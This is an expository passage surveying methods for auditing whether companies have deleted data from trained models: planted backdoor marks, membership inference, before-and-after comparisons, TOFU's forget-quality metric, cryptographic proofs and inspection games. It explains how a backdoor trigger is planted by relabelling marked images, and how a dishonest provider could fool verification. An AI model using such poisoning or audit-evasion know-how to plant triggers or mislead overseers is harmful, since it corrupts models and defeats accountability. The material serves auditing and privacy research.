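*Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses planted marks to test models that return only a label. Each user who wants to check for deletion later picks a private pattern and a target label at random. For CIFAR-10, the pattern is four pixels set to a fixed value. The user adds it to some of their images, changes the labels of those images to the target label, say "ship", and submits all their data. The network learns to label images with this pattern as "ship", but classifies unmarked images as usual. Attackers use the same technique, known as a backdoor, to sabotage models.

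After asking for deletion, the user sends the model new images with the pattern and counts the answers that match the target label (hits). The null hypothesis is that the company deleted the data and hits occur at a chance rate $h_0$. The alternative is that the company kept the data and hits occur at a much higher rate $h_1$. The user can estimate $h_1$ by querying the model before asking for deletion, and $h_0$ by trying a new pattern that nobody has used in training. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are about equal, either the pattern did not work or the company never used the data.

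Suppose the user sends $n$ marked images and accuses the company if there are at least $c$ hits. If each image is an independent trial, the two error rates are the tails of two binomial distributions:

$$\Pr[\text{false accusation}]=\sum_{j=c}^{n}\binom{n}{j}h_0^{\,j}(1-h_0)^{n-j},\qquad \Pr[\text{miss}]=\sum_{j=0}^{c-1}\binom{n}{j}h_1^{\,j}(1-h_1)^{n-j}.$$

On CIFAR-10, $h_0$ was 7.75 per cent and $h_1$ was 95.67 per cent. With 30 queries, a company that deleted the data would produce 2.3 hits on average. The probability of eight or more hits would be 0.0016, and of nine or more 0.0003, so a user who wants to keep false accusations below one in 1,000 sets the threshold at nine. A company that kept the data would produce 28.7 hits on average and would fall below that threshold with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. If the user raised the threshold to 17, each error would have a probability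 of about six in a trillion.

In these experiments, 5 per cent of users took part and marked half their data. With 30 queries, both error rates were below 0.001 on all six datasets, and the marks hardly affected the model's ordinary accuracy (on CIFAR-10 it fell from 91.0 to 90.5 per cent). But these error rates use hit rates averaged over users. Sommer and colleagues also estimated how often individual users would miss undeleted data:

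| Dataset | Hits if deleted | Hits if kept | Miss rate from average hit rates | Miss rate, one user | Miss rate, three users together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwriting) | 11.0% | 95.6% | 3 × 10⁻²² | 2.1% | below 0.001% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 95.7% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3.8% | below 0.001% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 93.9% | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.04% | below 0.001% |
| AG News (text) | 26.5% | 95.6% | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 8.1% | 0.04% |

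The binomial formula assumes that every user has the same hit rate, but some marks work better than others, and all 30 answers depend on the same mark and model. Allowing for this raises the miss rate for one CIFAR-10 user from 4 × 10⁻²⁴ to 3.8 per cent. A few users also got many hits from models that had never trained on their data, probably because someone else had picked a similar pattern and the same label. Sommer and colleagues recommend that users pool their results.

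A user acting alone could instead use the ranking test. They would draw 999 other combinations of pattern and label at random, measure the hit rate of each on the same model, and accuse the company only if their own combination had the highest rate. The chance of a false accusation is then at most one in 1,000, whatever marks other people have used. At 30 queries per combination, the test would take 30,000 queries.

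### What the marks cannot test

In most of these experiments, the "deleted" users' data had never been in the training set, so the results show that the test can distinguish a model trained on all of a user's data from one trained on none of it. Partial deletion is harder to detect. When Sommer and colleagues removed a random 70 per cent of the marked training images, the hit rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 25 per cent, and a test with 30 queries missed the remaining data about 80 per cent of the time.

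The user also needs a fair number of records. On EMNIST, a single participant who marked 50 training images got a hit rate of 48 per cent, and one who marked 100 got 78 per cent. Someone with one photograph in the training set cannot use this method. A patient whose hospital supplied the scans cannot use it either, because the patient had no chance to mark them. The method also doesn't work for data submitted before anyone planned an audit, because the marks must be in place before training.

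Even a clear result applies only to the marked records. In *TAPE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran an approximate unlearning method on MNIST. The hit rate on marked images fell to zero, but the network still classified about 80 per cent of the ordinary deleted images correctly. They conclude that a network loses marks faster than genuine data. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because accuracy on new images was also about 80 per cent. The network may have retained nothing specific to the ordinary deleted images and simply classified them as well as digits it had never seen. Still, a mark is an artificial association between four pixels and a false label, and there is no reason to expect it to fade at the same rate as the rest of what the network learned.

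### Guessing whether the record was in the training set

Membership inference does not require marked records. The auditor runs the deleted records through a classifier that distinguishes training records from new ones. If the classifier labels them "new", the auditor counts the deletion as a success.

Such a classifier often has very little power. Sommer and colleagues tried a simple one as a baseline, using 30 records and a false accusation rate of 0.001. It missed undeleted data 95 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 per cent of the time on EMNIST, where the network was almost as accurate on new images as on its training images.

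A better classifier would not entirely solve the problem. In *SMI* (2026), Sun, Wei and colleagues point out that the classifier is trained to separate records that shaped the model from records that had no part in training. A deleted record belongs to neither group, because the model was first fitted to it and then moved away from it during unlearning.

Suppose the network's confidence averages 0.95 on training photographs and 0.75 on new ones, so the classifier labels a photograph "new" when the confidence is below 0.85. Gradient ascent lowers the confidence on the deleted photographs to 0.30, so the classifier labels them all "new" and the deletion passes the test. But a network that had never seen these photographs would have a confidence of about 0.75 on them, so anyone who knows the normal range can tell that the company tried to erase them.

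Sun and colleagues also argue that this kind of error is unavoidable, but their proof gives an upper limit on the classifier's error, with an extra term for the mismatch between the groups. A higher limit shows only that the error may be larger.

Their alternative, statistical membership inference, treats the deleted records as a blend of the two known groups and estimates the share ρ that behaves like new records. With confidence as the only measurement, one could estimate it from the averages:

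$$\rho=\frac{\text{training average}-\text{deleted average}}{\text{training average}-\text{new average}} .$$

If the deleted photographs averaged 0.79, ρ would be 0.16/0.20, or 80 per cent. The actual method compares many internal features of the network at once. It needs no additional training, but it requires access to those features, and a stable estimate takes about 200 deleted records.

For fully retrained image classifiers, the estimate was between 90 and 94 per cent instead of 100. It was 62 to 78 per cent for SCRUB and 55 to 69 per cent for fine-tuning. This order is plausible, but a company whose model scores 88 per cent cannot tell how far it is from perfect deletion without retraining to find out what perfect deletion would score. Sun and colleagues give a range for each estimate by resampling the deleted records, but that range does not cover the variation between training runs,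 so it does not show how another retrained model would have scored.

The blend assumption also conflicts with the paper's own criticism of membership inference. If deleted records are a third kind of record, they need not lie between the other two. In the simplified version, the photographs with a confidence of 0.30 give a ρ of 3.25, which the method would cap at 1 and report as complete forgetting.

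Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also do without the classifier in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*. They treat statistical dependence among the model's outputs on a whole subset of records as a sign that the subset was in the training data. Again, finding no such dependence does not show that the model matches one retrained without the subset.

### Comparing the model before and after

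In Wang and colleagues' method, TAPE, the user sends the model the same small set of queries before and after the deletion and subtracts one set of answers from the other. The user also simulates deletions by shifting the original model's parameters slightly, in a direction computed from each record. The user then trains a second network on these simulations to reconstruct a record from the difference that its deletion makes to the answers. If this network can reconstruct the deleted record from the real difference, Wang and colleagues conclude that the company has removed information about the record.

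When 20 images were deleted from CIFAR-10 under SISA, their reconstructions had an average similarity to the originals of 0.973 out of a maximum of 1. A further classifier detected whether the images had been unlearned with 97 per cent accuracy. On STL-10, another image collection, the similarity was only 0.174, but the classifier's accuracy was still 84 per cent. The CIFAR-10 audit took 113 seconds, compared with 673 seconds for an audit based on marks, which has to include the original training.

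The similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. It measures the angle between two lists of pixel values, so any two plain grey images with positive pixel values score 1, however bright or dark they are. The deleted images in most of these tests also contained small perturbations that strengthened the signal. Simulating the deletions also requires the model's gradients (how its loss would change with each parameter), which a company's public interface does not normally provide.

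Even a perfect reconstruction of the record would show only that the model changed in a way connected with it, because a company that made half the necessary correction would also leave a recognisable difference. Publishing both versions of a model can expose the people who asked for deletion, since an outsider can make the same comparison as the user.

### The "forget quality" of language models

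*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test for language models. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then trained language models on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors do not exist, the models could not have learned about them elsewhere. The task is to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs).

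The test measures how strongly a model prefers the truth. For each question there is a paraphrase of the right answer, such as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and five wrong answers in the same form, such as one that names Romance. The truth ratio is

$$R=\frac{\text{average probability of the wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the paraphrased right answer}},$$

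with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the right one has 0.5, the ratio is 0.4, so the model favours the truth. A model that knows nothing about the author should have a ratio closer to 1.

Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every question in the forget set, once for the unlearned model and once for a model trained only on the retain set. They then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap $D$ between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of ratios. If 70 per cent of one model's ratios are below 0.6 and 50 per cent of the other's are, the gap at that point is 0.2. Maini and colleagues call the test's p-value the "forget quality" and take a high value as a sign of strong forgetting.

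"TOFU: A Task of Fictitious Unlearning for LLMs" describes the NeurIPS unlearning competition's approach, which uses hundreds of models, as infeasible for language models. Its own test compares one unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data. The sample consists of questions rather than training runs, so the test cannot separate the effect of incomplete deletion from the ordinary differences between two retrained models.

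A high p-value is also a poor score in itself, since failing to find a difference is not evidence of equality. How easily the test finds one depends on the number of questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

$$p\approx 2\exp\left(-n D^2\right)$$

for a forget set of $n$ questions. With a gap of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.40 for 40 questions, 0.0007 for 200, and 0.0000002 for 400. The same discrepancy counts as successful forgetting in the smallest task and as complete failure in the largest. *TULIP* (2026) still uses the p-value as a score, including on a forget set of only 20 questions about a sales contract. With so few questions, the gap has to exceed 0.4 before the test rejects at the 5 per cent level.

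A higher p-value doesn't show that one method deletes data better than another. If the test's assumptions held, perfect deletion would produce every p-value between 0 and 1 equally often, so a method that scores 0.9 is not better than one that scores 0.3. But the test assumes independent samples, and both models answer the same questions. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, which makes the two distributions more alike and raises the p-values.

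The test also does not compare the ratios question by question. If the retrained model has ratios of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on four questions and the unlearned model has the same values in reverse order, the gap is zero, although the two models' ratios differ on every question. The result also depends on how the right answer is worded, as *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found by comparing the original answers with paraphrases.

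A more informative report would give the gap itself with a confidence interval, and the gap between two separately retrained models for comparison.

### Checking the measure on retrained models

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, propose that auditors test a measure on models known to have forgotten the deleted data before using it in an audit. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records from each of two collections, ArxivMIA (summaries of scientific papers) and BookMIA (extracts from books). They then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 200 of the records, using three random seeds for each combination of model and collection.

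Gulati and Wunder examined a common measure that scores each record by the model's loss relative to the loss before fine-tuning, then compares the deleted records with 300 "unseen" ones. The result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen record from one group scores higher than one from the other. Auditors usually interpret an AUC near 0.5 as forgetting, because the score then no longer separates the groups. The retrained models should therefore have had AUCs close to 0.5, and Gulati and Wunder accepted anything from 0.45 to 0.55.

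| Collection | Llama, retrained | Qwen, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

On BookMIA, the measure gave failing results to models that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted records, probably because the "unseen" extracts came from different books. BookMIA's labels indicate which books were probably in the model's original training data, but the audit concerned later fine-tuning. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the unseen extracts with unused ones from the same pool as the deleted records, the AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this correction after seeing the problem and tried it only on Qwen.

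The error can also make a company's deletion look better than it is. With Llama and the original comparison, correct deletion gives a score of 0.122, so a model with a seemingly reassuring score of 0.5 would be far from the retrained one.

A measure that passes this check is usable but not sufficient, because a ruined model can also have an AUC of 0.5. Gulati and Wunder therefore also required the loss on the deleted records to move at least half as far as it does under retraining, while the loss on the retained records stayed nearly unchanged. They allowed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to rise by no more than 10 per cent.

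On ArxivMIA with Llama, the retrained models met all the requirements with every seed. None of the tested versions of three approximate methods did. One of these methods alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. At four of its seven strengths, the average AUC was in the accepted range, but perplexity on the retained text rose to between 13 and 49 million times its previous level.

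The accepted range is somewhat strict. With 200 deleted and 300 comparison records, a perfectly unlearned model would fall outside it by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so roughly one perfect method in six would fail with at least one of three seeds. This strictness cannot explain the failures in perplexity. The results cover only small models and one resource-efficient form of fine-tuning, and Gulati and Wunder do not conclude that the three methods fail in general.

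In their controls, ordinary further training on 200 new records, with nothing deleted, moved the loss on the forget set by 13 per cent of the retraining effect on ArxivMIA and by 6 per cent on BookMIA. An auditor comparing a model before and after a deletion request could mistake such a change for partial deletion.

Under exact retraining, the change in loss between the two versions of the model distinguished deleted records from other records almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. But Gulati and Wunder project that if there were 100 other records for every deleted one, only 37 to 79 per cent of the records flagged by their two best detectors would be deleted records.

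This approach combines the two kinds of audit. The auditor retrains a few times to find out whether a measure can be trusted, then applies it to individual models without retraining for every request. To do this, the auditor must know what the company used for fine-tuning and be able to repeat the process. An outsider who doesn't know the training data cannot check the measure this way.

### Asking in another language

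A user can also ask a language model about the same fact in many ways, so an audit that tries only one can miss much of what the model retains. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, note that thorough tests may take thousands of queries, across different languages and kinds of inference, even for a single record.

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested this with translations of the TOFU questions. They made models forget 20 authors in one language and then asked about those authors in others, counting a p-value above 0.1 as successful forgetting. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3. The paper does not report the gaps, which are calculated here from its p-values using the approximation above with 400 questions.

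| Unlearned in | Asked in | p-value | Gap before unlearning | Gap after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.257 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| English | Spanish | 0.197 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| English | Hindi | 0.040 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 0.154 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Hindi | English | 0.002 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Hindi | Italian | 0.0000009 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Judged by the p-values, forgetting in English carried over to Spanish but not to Hindi, and forgetting in Hindi did not carry over to English or Italian. The gaps show a more gradual pattern. Unlearning in English closed about two thirds of the gap in Hindi and only narrowly failed the test, since a p-value of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about 0.087. Unlearning in Hindi left much more of the gap in Italian.

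A gap does not prove that the model still retains information about the authors, because the test can reject for any difference from the retrained model, including damage. Unlearning in English also lowered Llama's general performance in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. To distinguish retained information from damage, an auditor would have to check whether the truth ratios still favour the right answers more than the retrained model's do. Lizzo and Heck used one unlearning method for these comparisons, and invented facts learned in fine-tuning may behave differently from personal data from a model's original training.

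## What does a passed test prove if the company is not trusted?

An auditor always depends on the company for something, whether its code, its training data or access to its model. A company has little reason to fail a test on purpose, so a failed test is good evidence against it even if nobody trusts it. A pass is weaker evidence, because neither the significance level nor the test's power gives the chance that a company trying to deceive the auditor would pass. The significance level limits only the chance of a false accusation, and a power calculation assumes a particular way of failing to delete data.

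### What the tests take on trust

An auditor who repeatedly tests a company's code learns nothing about its deployed model if the company made that model some other way. Testing the deployed model directly avoids this problem only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else.

The trials must also be independent, so the auditor should draw the random seeds. The auditor must see every result, because providers may present verification results selectively, as Xue and colleagues warn. With 300 trials, the sub-model test misses a true rate of 0.60 about 7 per cent of the time. If a company with this flaw ran ten such audits and published only the most favourable, it would have about a 52 per cent chance of showing a pass.

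Finally, the company must treat audited requests like all others. An auditor can make this more likely by waiting until the company has handled the requests and then choosing at random which ones to check. If the company neglects one request in ten and a check always reveals neglect, 30 random checks will all come out clean only about 4 per cent of the time. If the company knew in advance which 30 requests the auditor would check, clean results would show nothing about the rest. Users who mark their own records, as in Athena, at least don't have to tell the company about the test.

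These assumptions matter in practice, because research has shown that a dishonest provider can mislead verification schemes.

### The same model from different data

Three customers spent 10, 20 and 60 euros, and the company published their average, 30. A fourth customer then spends 30 euros, which leaves the average unchanged. If she later asks for deletion, the company will publish the same figure whether it recalculates the average without her or ignores her request, so nobody can tell from the figure whether her record was used.

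Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the same problem affects neural networks. Each training step depends on the average effect of a group of records, which can be nearly the same for different groups. They prove that for any tolerance, however small, there are datasets with no records in common that could have produced the same model to within that tolerance. The finished parameters therefore cannot prove that a company didn't use a particular record. Nor can a log of the training steps, because it shows only that the listed records could have produced the model.

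Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants theirs back, it is unclear whether the builder has to change the castle at all. They conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of a procedure. The company must use a procedure that removes a record's effect, and must provide evidence that outsiders can examine to show it carried out the procedure correctly.

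They mainly criticise a definition under which a model has forgotten a record if its parameters are close to some that retraining could have produced. Under that definition, a company could sometimes do nothing and claim success. The (ε, δ) definition is stricter because it compares probabilities. For example, full retraining could produce any of the lopsided pairs of sub-models that Gupta and colleagues saw under SISA, but far less often.

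Thudi and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that someone could also match the whole distribution of models by sampling the training records differently. But that would change the learning algorithm, which the guarantee fixes beforehand. Repeated trials are therefore still evidence about the procedure the auditor ran. They don't show whether the company ran the same procedure for a particular customer, and Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods remain useful if someone verifies this.

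The argument is a stronger objection to tests of a single finished model, but mainly when they are meant to show that a record was absent. If a model favours a random number that a news site planted in an article, that is still strong evidence that the company used the article. Failing to detect the number is much weaker evidence that the company did not use the article, because the model may have learned from it without memorising the number.

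Substitutes for a given record may also be hard to find. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how much of the space of possible records would have almost the same effect on a training step. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the volume is at most a constant times

$$\tau^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted difference, $d$ is the number of values describing a record, and $r$ counts the directions in which changing a record hardly affects the step. If $d$ is 10, $r$ is 2 and $\tau$ is 0.01, this is one hundred-millionth, times the constant. A company would therefore usually need very unusual data to support a false claim, and statistical tests on its supposed training data could reveal this. The auditor would have to see those data, however, and the argument is less reassuring for real datasets that contain near-duplicates.

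In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) go further and propose abandoning comparisons with retrained models in favour of statistical guarantees on what the deployed model outputs. They think a model that was trained on someone's data but is certified not to reveal it is better than one that never saw the data but might reveal it anyway.

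An auditor could check such a promise by sampling. If 300 randomly drawn questions produced no leak, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the leak rate on such questions was below 1 per cent. But this holds only if the company treats the auditor's questions like anyone else's, and the result would not show whether the company had deleted the data or only filtered the system's outputs.

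One of Alkhatib and colleagues' objections also doesn't apply to the (ε, δ) definition, which limits the probability of every event, including every way the model might answer. They point out that two models with nearly identical parameters can behave very differently, which is a good argument against measuring the distance between parameters.

### Proving the computation

Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a company proves that it carried out a particular calculation. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, by Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, turns this idea into a protocol for deletion. The protocol uses hashes, which are short codes computed from data in a way that makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same code. It also uses SNARKs, which are short proofs that a calculation gave a certain result. Others can check these proofs without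 seeing the underlying data.

In the example of the clinic from which Ms Berg requested deletion, the protocol would work like this:

1. The clinic publishes hashes of its training records and its model, which commit it to both. It also proves that the agreed training program produces this model from these records.
2. When Ms Berg asks for deletion, the clinic runs the agreed unlearning program, publishes new hashes, and proves that the program produced the new model.
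3. The clinic adds her record to a list of deleted records that can only grow. It proves to her that her record is on this list and that no record is on both the deleted list and the training list.
4. With every later update, the clinic proves again that no deleted record has returned.

A single proof at the time of deletion would not be enough, because Ms Berg would not know whether the clinic had trained the original model as it claimed, or whether the next update would bring her record back. An auditor she trusts can check the proofs for her.

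If all the proofs are valid, the company ran the agreed program on the committed records, and Ms Berg's record is no longer among them. The program may still leave some of her record's influence in the model. For example, amnesiac unlearning, one of the methods that Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented, subtracts the parameter changes computed directly from the deleted record but leaves its indirect effect on later training steps. Statistical tests therefore complement the cryptographic proofs by checking how well the program removes a record's influence.

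The proofs cover only the committed training set. They cannot show that the clinic has erased Ms Berg's record from its backups, and Eisenhofer and colleagues treat secure erasure as a separate problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*zkUnlearner*, 2025) consider it inherently impossible to stop a company with direct access to data from secretly passing them to others. The proofs also do not show which model answers the clinic's queries. That would require further proofs about the answers themselves. In the 2022 version of their paper, Eisenhofer and colleagues also exclude the case where the same data are added again under another user's identifier, because an honest user might have identical data.

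Training also needs random choices, and Wang and colleagues argue that a correct proof is not enough if the company controls those choices. They propose using a cryptographic function to make the choices, so that the company can't manipulate them and others can verify them. This has much the same purpose as letting the auditor draw the seeds in a statistical test.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tried the protocol on very small models. The table shows the times for training on 100 artificial records of ten values each, with three passes through the data, on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory.

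| Model | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network, two hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Neural network, four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

Proving the deletion of ten records from the linear model took 4 minutes 58 seconds with retraining, 2 minutes 18 seconds with amnesiac unlearning, and 53 seconds with a method similar to gradient ascent. Proving that an individual record was on the deleted list took less than a second.

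With real datasets, the time to produce a proof for a linear model rose in proportion to the amount of data, up to 13 minutes 36 seconds for 3,324 values. At that rate, a linear model trained on the 16,000 CIFAR-10 images in the two-shard SISA experiment, with 3,072 values each, would need about 140 days. A convolutional network needs far more computation per image. The protocol can use any secure proof system, so a faster one would shorten these times.

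A company could instead run training and deletion inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs its results. This avoids the heavy computation that proofs require, but users must then trust the processor's manufacturer. Eisenhofer and colleagues list other drawbacks, including limited memory, difficulties with graphics processors, and attacks that exploit indirect signals from the hardware.

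### Paying for inspections

A regulator that cannot demand a proof for every deletion can still inspect companies and fine those it catches. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a company and an auditor. The company chooses ε. A small ε means thorough deletion but a less accurate model, and an infinite ε means ignoring the requests. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, $m$, and pays $c$ for each. If any inspection finds a problem, the company pays a fine $p$ and must delete the data to a required standard.

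Each inspection is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the model was trained without the deleted data. Write FA for the probability of a false alarm and MD for the probability of a missed detection. The two-sided guarantee requires

$$FA+e^{\varepsilon}MD\ge 1-\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{\varepsilon}FA+MD\ge 1-\delta .$$

Lin and colleagues rearrange the first inequality to get a lower bound on the chance of a miss:

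$$MD\;\ge\;\xi e^{-\varepsilon},\qquad\text{where } \xi=1-\delta-FA .$$

With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a negligible δ, ξ is 0.95. If ε is 1, an inspection misses the problem at least 35 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor's test is good enough to reach this minimum and that inspections are independent. The company then escapes detection in all $m$ inspections with probability $(\xi e^{-\varepsilon})^m$, so

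$$\Pr[\text{detection}]=1-\xi^{m}e^{-m\varepsilon}.$$

Three inspections would reduce the chance of a miss from 35 to about 4 per cent.

This is too optimistic, because the second inequality is often stricter. With the same 5 per cent false alarm rate and ε = 1, it requires a miss rate of at least 86 per cent, as in the earlier example of an observer with a single model. A test can reach the minimum that Lin and colleagues assume only if ε is at least about 2.9. The table shows the chance that a company fails at least one inspection, first using their formula and then using the best test that both inequalities allow.

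| Inspections | Company that retrained | ε = 1, Lin and colleagues' formula | ε = 1, best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 65% | 14% |
| 3 | 14% | 96% | 35% |
| 10 | 40% | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 20 | 64% | over 99.9% | 95% |

If any failed inspection counts as proof of guilt, a company that retrained perfectly has a 40 per cent chance of a fine after ten inspections, as the first column of percentages shows. Keeping the total risk near 5 per cent would require a false alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent per inspection, and ten inspections would then catch the company with ε = 1 at most 13 per cent of the time. It is better to pool the results and count the failed inspections, as the sub-model test does with its trials.

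Independent tests are also hard to achieve. If the auditor inspects the same deployed model ten times, the inspections count as a single test, so the 14 per cent limit still applies at an overall false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests of one model may have correlated errors and leave this to future work. The larger figures in the table would require separately trained models.

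To find the auditor's best choice, Lin and colleagues set ξ to 1. The auditor keeps adding inspections until the extra fine revenue expected from another one no longer covers its cost, which gives

$$m=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{c}.$$

With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per inspection, the auditor would pay for about seven inspections of a company with ε = 0.1 but only three of a company with ε = 1, which is easier to catch. If ε were below 0.05, inspections would cost more than the fines they could be expected to bring in, so the auditor would do none.

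This explains why, surprisingly, the auditor's best response is to inspect less when fines and deletion volumes are both high. When people request the deletion of a larger share of the data, thorough deletion reduces accuracy more, so the company chooses a higher ε. In simulations with a fine of 20, the auditor's best response was to inspect less once requests covered more than 4.5 per cent of the data. Lin and colleagues also find that each further increase in fines improves compliance by less, and that some inspection is always worthwhile in equilibrium (where neither side would gain by changing its choice alone).

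They then compare secret inspection plans with plans that the auditor announces in advance. Announcing the number of inspections always gives the auditor a higher overall payoff, because the auditor can take the company's reaction into account. But if the auditor gives enough weight to revenue over compliance, the announced plan has fewer inspections than the secret one, and the company deletes less thoroughly.

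The simulations used a logistic regression model trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Announced plans raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563 per cent over secret ones, and the company's by up to 41 per cent. The auditor's payoff combines fine revenue, inspection costs and the thoroughness of deletion, so these percentages depend on how one weighs money against privacy. A small gain can also produce a large percentage when the original payoff is close to zero.

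In the version with secret plans, the auditor cannot influence the company's choice of ε, so the optimal number of inspections is the one that leaves the auditor the most fine revenue after inspection costs. That number may not be best for the people who asked for deletion. The model also assumes that the auditor knows how much accuracy the company loses by deleting data. Lin and colleagues argue that their predictions fit increasing audits in parts of the EU and less frequent ones in China, but comparing two jurisdictions that differ in many other ways is a weak test.

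The optimistic detection formula is a more serious problem. With the simulation's settings (a fine of 20 and deletion of 5 per cent of the data), the paper's equations give an ε of about 0.14 and roughly seven inspections. Under the formula, these inspections would catch the company about 63 per cent of the time. But the simulations set ξ to 0.99, which implies a false alarm rate of at most 1 per cent. Under the second inequality, seven independent inspections would then catch the company at most 8 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a company that had retrained perfectly. So the result about reducing inspections may not hold with realistic tests.

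Fines are easier to justify for gross violations, such as ignoring requests altogether, because a good test can detect them reliably. Suppose a company would save 100,000 euros by ignoring a request, the auditor checks one request in five, and a check detects the violation 95 per cent of the time. The company has a 19 per cent chance of a fine, so the fine must exceed about 526,000 euros to make ignoring the request unprofitable. A fine of that size also gives the company a reason to honour unchecked requests, as long as it can't tell in advance which ones the auditor will check.
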